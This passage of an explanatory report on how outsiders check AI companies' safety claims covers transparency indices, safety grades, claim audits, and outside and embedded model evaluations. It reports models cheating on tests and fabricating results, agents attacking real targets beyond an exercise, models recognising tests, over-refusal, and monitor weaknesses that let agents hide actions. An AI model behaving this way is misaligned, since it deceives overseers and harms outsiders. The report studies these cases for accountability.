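| Outside auditor | It names the auditor, the models examined and the dates, and the auditor publishes its own conclusions | It names no auditor, or only the company describes the findings |
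| Board committee | It names the members and the dates on which they received the auditor's reports | Company executives sit on the committee, or known problems stay open without explanation |

A more lenient reading of the third promise would accept any contract with any outside evaluator. Some of the companies already worked with outside evaluators before they signed, and OpenAI had pledged earlier in September to let embedded evaluators in. By that standard, those companies kept the promise on the day they made it, and the public learns nothing new from their keeping it.

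### What companies disclose

Researchers who compile a disclosure index decide what a company ought to tell the public, then count how much of it the company has disclosed, whether or not it promised to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model is like, and what happens once people use it.

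For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. IBM got 95 out of 100, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power behind their models, and how people use those models. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much a good result depends on the model having already seen the answers.

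The average rose sharply between the first two editions and then fell back, but the researchers changed their method both times.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Many new indicators and several new companies; researchers gathered the information for six companies |

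Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from asking companies to submit reports. Those that did published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. The public gained from this, but it also means that the score partly measures whether a company is willing to submit a report.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, partly because new companies were added. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, but the questions had also changed. The clearest sign of a retreat is when a company stops publishing a particular fact. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

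Each indicator comes with notes and an example of a satisfactory answer, so a company can learn how to raise its score. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Writing reports to raise the score does some good, because it makes facts public. But a careless company with a diligent communications team could also raise its score this way, so the score is better evidence of effort in reporting than of care.

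Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. Applicants in Spence's hiring model behave similarly, getting just enough schooling to meet the employer's standard.

### Grading safety from the outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to give each company a score of up to 4.3.

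The table sets the July 2026 results beside those that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | D | F |
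| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | D- | F |

The changes at the top are too small to mean much, especially as the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. xAI's score fell by almost half, partly because the company stopped answering the institute's survey and partly because reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. The score alone can't show how much of the fall came from worse conduct and how much from the missing survey answers.

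The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information, where publishing counts directly toward the grade. They got their worst for existential safety, meaning their preparation for AI systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Companies also get credit under one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and under another for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, though a careful company could disagree with that call. But nine of the 37 indicators, covering current harms, draw partly on other people's tests of the models and on reported incidents. A company can't improve those results by writing a better policy.

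The reviewers' comments are more informative than the averages. The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development in dangerous circumstances. Any reader can check the second finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' documents.

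The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety from one that publishes little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI. A different panel might have graded more generously, particularly on existential safety, though that doesn't make these reviewers' grades wrong.

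Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to grading Mistral on safeguards that its customers control, but it does less to explain why Mistral had published no safety framework and had not answered the survey. Releasing weights also does not guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points on the transparency index for models they had released openly.

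Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. If so, the index may improve companies' behaviour even where it measures that behaviour badly.

A company's results can differ widely between studies. IBM got 95 on the transparency index but 53% on the White House commitments, with zero for protecting model weights. OpenAI came first on those commitments, but in 2025 it was second from last among the six companies that had appeared in every edition of the transparency index. Meta was last of those six and rose two places in the institute's next ranking. The researchers asked different questions at different times, so all of these results could be right, and a high score means little unless people know what it was given for.

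Agreement between the studies isn't fully independent confirmation. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the study of the White House commitments and the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks. All the studies also depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, so a false document could cause errors in all of them.

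### How many published claims can anyone check?

Two audits presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, assessed individual claims rather than companies. One, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany models) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. On a three-point scale, the audit rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

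In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury used a stricter standard, asking whether outsiders could validate a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, only 21%, or about 13, passed. Even if the claims were a random sample, there are so few that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept.

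The two percentages measure different things, because a claim can be well supported in a document and still be impossible for an outsider to reproduce. Mahule's figures also come from a site that hosts models by all sorts of people and from a university's test reports, so they don't specifically describe the leading developers. Neither audit found that the remaining claims were false, and a company may have done excellent tests but described them badly.

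The main faults Chaudhury found were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. A developer could fix these faults in a claim like this invented one: "Our model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks."

The wording is the easiest part to repair. The company has to say which version of the model it means, what counts as a refusal, and how often "reliably" is. It then has to describe the test, including how many requests the model received, who wrote them, what settings it ran under, and who marked the answers. Finally, somebody outside the company needs to be able to run the test again. The claim might then read:

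"The version we released on 1 March, with the settings our customers get, refused 490 of 500 requests for help breaking into computers. An outside laboratory wrote the requests, kept them from us, and marked the answers, counting partial help as a failure. The laboratory will repeat the test with 500 new requests of the same kind for any customer who asks."

If the claim is wrong, an outsider can now show it. The original test had 10 failures. If a repeat had 12, the difference could easily be chance, but 40 would mean that something was wrong with the claim or that the model had changed.

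The new version also shows that the old one should have given little reassurance. If a model refuses 98% of requests and each rewording has an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 35 versions would have about an even chance of succeeding. A developer that publishes the precise claim lets readers make this calculation, which they can't do for a competitor that says only "reliably".

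## Outside tests: evaluations the developer did not design

The outside laboratory in that invented claim about cyberattacks had the released model, its own questions and the freedom to repeat the test for anyone who asked. Real evaluators rarely have all three. The developer owns the model, so it can influence the result at almost every stage.

### From the agreement to the release

An outside test normally begins with a contract between the developer and the evaluator. Because companies mostly accept tests voluntarily, the developer chooses who does the testing and what they test. It can invite biologists, for example, and leave out people who study deception. The contract also specifies what the evaluator must keep secret.

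The developer then supplies a model, which may be the version planned for release or an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). The evaluator may get it with or without its usual safeguards, for a month or for a few days.

The evaluator runs tasks in a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model and lets it use tools. Much of the work is elicitation, or getting the model to perform as well as it can. The developer's advice can prevent a misleadingly low score, but an evaluator who relies on it is a little less independent. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a setup guide for OpenAI's coding harness.

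Someone then has to grade the results, which is difficult when a model reaches the right answer by a method the task forbade. The developer often sees the report before the public does, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Sometimes the results first appear publicly in the developer's own document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, includes summaries of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research and others.

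The developer decides whether to release the model. For Astra, outside testers only supplied evidence, an internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided.

### What access consists of

An evaluator's "access" can mean very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes among access to the model, information about it, and time.

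Outside evaluators get one of four levels of access to a model. Some get no access before release. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or let evaluators switch off classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change all the model's internal calculations.

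Charnock and colleagues grade the information a company gives outside evaluators about its training data, the set-up of the released product, its own tests, and its safeguards. Each is graded as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the company's own tests, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement on whether they contradict the evaluator's findings. A substantial one describes the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts.

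The time outside evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

They combine the three into access levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
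|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that evaluators can switch off | Mostly minimal, with more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
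| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal workings | Adds a breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

These levels of access are different from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Many evaluators don't get even AL1 because they have too little time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, but found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

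More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for missing another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, may be very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Deeper access also creates problems for a careful developer, because evaluators could leak weaknesses in the safeguards or work out trade secrets from the model's internal data, and company staff have to supervise the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues expect that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site work could control most of these risks, as they do in other industries.

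### How a dangerous model can pass

One of OpenAI's own tests of Astra shows how easily limited access can lead an evaluator to wrongly report that they found no danger. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI treats 80% as the warning threshold. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. An outsider who had access only to the ordinary version and counted refusals as wrong answers would report that the model was well below the threshold.

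But Astra had refused or only partly answered about 16 of the questions. OpenAI counted those as correct, which raised the score to 90%. That is an upper limit, since the model might not have answered all of them correctly, but 10 more correct answers would have been enough to reach the threshold. An evaluator with a helpful-only version of the model could test how many of them it answers correctly.

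Ending a test too early can also hide a capability. When OpenAI's staff set Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, so a one-day test would have missed the capability. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release. AISI likewise found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability.

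Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's staff did see successful attacks, on the browser and on a hardened operating system. The targets and the amount of computing used may have differed, but OpenAI's own test gave the more alarming result.

Evaluators need many runs to detect rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who tried 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour never appears in *n* independent runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 runs.

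### The GPT-4 work of 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team looked for signs that the model could gain resources and act on its own. People could easily have mistaken this testing for an audit that GPT-4 had passed.

METR later corrected this, writing that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release.

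The team also had too little access. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI disclosed these limits from the start in its system card and said that a reliable judgment would need further experiments on the final model. But anyone who heard only that outsiders had tested GPT-4 would have missed the limits.

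### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested for flattery, cooperation with misuse and attempts at self-preservation. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. In OpenAI's test for invented facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which limited their errors but also made them less useful.

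Each company let a competitor publish unfavourable results about its models. The findings couldn't stop a release, because the models were already on sale. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them, though it may hold back if the two companies are testing each other's models.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than its predecessor organization had to GPT-4. OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

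Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
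| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those four tasks out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to 50%, so whether these tasks fall within it depends on how the tester counts cheating.

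METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgment on the general trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI itself.

METR published the unflattering result about cheating on its own site. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by R&D World, also acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and made up research results. According to METR, OpenAI's review was informally understood as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. This gave it some editorial control, and nobody can know whether it would have used that control on a worse result. METR told readers not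 to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI first released Sol to a small group of partners. The company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes this limit to a request from the US government.

METR also found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected some of it internally and told METR. This suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, it may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional test before release can't distinguish between the two, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems, such as an embedded evaluator might have.

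### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure their full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

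The two Sol actions came from one of its 35 runs, and the rest came from nine of the 43 Mythos runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

AISI's own mistakes also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within bounds. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch this as it happened. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, and OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks in scope.

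AISI published this account itself, although it was embarrassing for AISI as well as for the two developers. It tightened its procedures and said it intended to have METR review the incident. The public could not buy the models in the form AISI had tested, so the finding didn't directly bear on a release.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra in a simulation of this kind of situation. Other language models played the part of the network, and Astra could not reach any real systems. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

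Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws that revealed the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test overstates the danger. However, in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond the limits set for them. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model.

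OpenAI published these findings in its system card on 3 September, the day of the release. In the card's opening summary, OpenAI cites its own tests and says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both claims could be true, since the tests differ. But OpenAI's account of AISI's test gave no rate for any earlier model, perhaps because AISI didn't have one yet, so people reading the card on release day could not compare Astra with earlier models on that test.

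The release went ahead with extra safeguards, including monitoring for out-of-scope behaviour. It is unclear how much AISI's findings influenced this. Irregular's results, by contrast, were part of the assessment in which OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level that requires its strongest protections. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, those involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol.

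### Which developers accept outside tests

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, most recently on Claude Opus 5.5. The other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, had no company involvement. xAI has also given METR access, but no xAI model is on the list.

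Companies missing from the list haven't necessarily refused. Google DeepMind and Microsoft, for example, have agreements with AISI. Accepting outside tests also doesn't guarantee that testers get good conditions. OpenAI names five outside testers in the Astra card and mentions four more private firms, but Apollo had only three days.

A company that publishes its model weights can't prevent outside tests, because anyone can download the model. Evaluators can then examine its internal workings in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have allowed. But if the developer isn't involved, evaluators can start only after release and know little about the training. These tests can reveal a lot about the model, but they are not evidence that the developer was willing to face scrutiny.

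### Recognised tests, artificial settings and easy questions

In 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, Apollo found written signs that Astra knew it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. If a model misbehaved in 2% of the runs it believed were real and never in those it recognised as tests, a test it recognised half the time would show misbehaviour in only 1% of runs.

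OpenAI has some evidence that test recognition doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and Astra received 53% fewer serious warnings than Sol. When OpenAI left out cases in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This can't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Hiding a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

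Results may not carry over to ordinary use even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Evaluators often remove safeguards that customers can't remove, and one sentence about internet access made a thirtyfold difference to Astra's behaviour. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's results describe what systems can do in controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk.

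Many tests have also become too easy. Astra got full marks on one public hacking test even at its lowest reasoning setting, though OpenAI suspects it remembered some old flaws from training. OpenAI has retired two earlier hacking tests and is considering retiring two on biology. A maximum score on a test of dangerous skills is at least a warning, although it doesn't show how far the skills extend. On a test of safeguards, a maximum score can be more misleading, because it looks like good news but may only mean the attacks are out of date.

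### What a pass shows, and what accepting the test shows

A pass supports only the narrow claim that this version of the model, under these settings, did not do a particular thing in a certain number of attempts by people with a certain amount of access. A failure is usually more informative about capability, since one genuine instance of the behavior proves that the model can do it, while a hundred unsuccessful attempts to elicit it may mean only that the testers needed more time.

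A developer's acceptance of an outside test is evidence that it is careful, but how strong that evidence is depends on the test's terms. Suppose that 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would accept a three-day test if they could approve the report. Starting from even odds, acceptance raises the probability that a developer is careful to only 60%. If 70% of careful developers but 20% of careless ones would accept a month of deep access and a report they couldn't block, acceptance raises that probability to 78%. These percentages are invented, but a careless developer does have more to fear from the longer test.

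OpenAI deserves more credit for letting METR describe Sol's cheating, and for publishing AISI's findings about Astra, than for inviting outside testers. But a company might tolerate these disclosures because it expects to lose few sales. It would give up more by promising, before anyone knew the result, that the evaluator could publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

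## Case reports: evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator needs access to a company's training records, monitoring logs and staff to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or only hides it better. Evaluators gained more of this access between October 2025 and November 2026. At first they checked a company's written argument, and later they worked inside its offices.

Evaluators who see trade secrets cannot publish everything they see, so developers ask for a redaction right, a contractual right to remove specified information from an evaluator's public report. This is narrower than editorial control, the power to decide what the report says and whether it is published. But a company can still make a conclusion much less convincing by removing the evidence for it.

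### METR's first review of a risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The company considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. It relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

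According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. They interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of the assumptions their judgment would depend on. They also asked some awkward follow-up questions, including about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

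METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had been overconfident about hidden reasoning. A model might have to write out its plans to carry out long, complicated sabotage, but it might never write down a simple bad motive or a suspicion that it was being tested. METR thought this was unlikely to be a serious problem in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

METR also disputed some smaller arguments. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR thought such a model might prefer to stay undetected until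 it had a better opportunity.

METR's review improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the difference doesn't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed, but METR confirms that the company addressed many of the earlier ones. As a side effect, readers never saw Anthropic's weaker draft, which would have given them some evidence of how carefully the company reasons when nobody is checking.

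Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of their disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR accepted the company's reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. It recommended that Anthropic summarize some of the removed material on how far Opus 4 had advanced over an earlier model, and Anthropic added some detail.

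Readers usually can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. Here METR, an outside reviewer, had read both the redacted and unredacted versions and could tell readers which it was. But readers still had to trust METR, and METR had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. A company determined to deceive its reviewers could probably have done so.

### More critical reviews in 2026

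METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time with two major disagreements. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them. It had also offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do, mainly a small survey of its own employees. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's tests.

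METR added that it was more confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it when a company decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. When METR asked about this for its March review, Anthropic said privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

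In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again used an employee survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

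That report contained no redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring and the survey. A company that only summarises its evidence has nothing to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a document is.

Anthropic kept working with METR after the May review. METR says it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews are an installment cost in CSET's sense, and a developer that wanted only compliments would have had good reason to stop in May. The delays are less impressive. Press coverage of the report began by mid-August, so the public had only Anthropic's account of its automated research for almost three months before METR published its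 assessment of that section.

### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator can look for problems that the company hasn't written about, whereas reviewers of a risk report start from the company's own argument. METR tried this on a small scale at Anthropic in early 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

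A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, which carries a Reuters report, says the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

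OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. This is close to the worst arrangement for outside readers, because they cannot tell an untouched summary from a heavily cut one. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Reuters reported in October that the companies worry evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. The concern is fair, and attackers can also steal from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

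### The September pledges and the November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic then pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

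Altman used the phrase "employee-like access". In October, METR suggested what this could mean for an outsider studying unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's suggestion that evaluators would ideally get access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task.

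- Apollo Research is to investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of models, is to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitoring system.
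- Transluce is to examine the tests of behaviour that OpenAI runs late in training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that it will look for what they miss or could do better.

Goodfire's work looks the least like an outside evaluation. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad the company is getting the help. Debugging a model may well make it safer, but the public needs findings written for outsiders to decide whether to trust OpenAI.

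Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow access, only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the staff's Slack messages. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

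OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The announced terms are consistent with her account, but employees can investigate more freely. An employee with a suspicion can usually ask a colleague about it or search the company's messages, while an evaluator restricted to approved models and people can pursue it only if it leads to one of them.

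Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord asks for an outside auditor, which is a much easier promise to keep than Altman's. OpenAI appears to him to be retreating from the pledge, but he hopes the pilot will be a step towards it. He gives the company credit for voluntarily signing agreements with credible partners.

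### Who controls what the public reads

Press accounts give different impressions of how much control OpenAI has over the evaluators. Mother Jones writes that OpenAI has the final say on much of what they will investigate. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo can publish independent conclusions. Both can be right, because Apollo can draw its own conclusions even though OpenAI decides much of what it investigates.

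The table compares three arrangements whose publication terms are known in some detail.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and who | 21 July to 11 August 2026; one researcher from each organisation | 12 August to 29 October 2026; a team from METR | Four months; a team of six |
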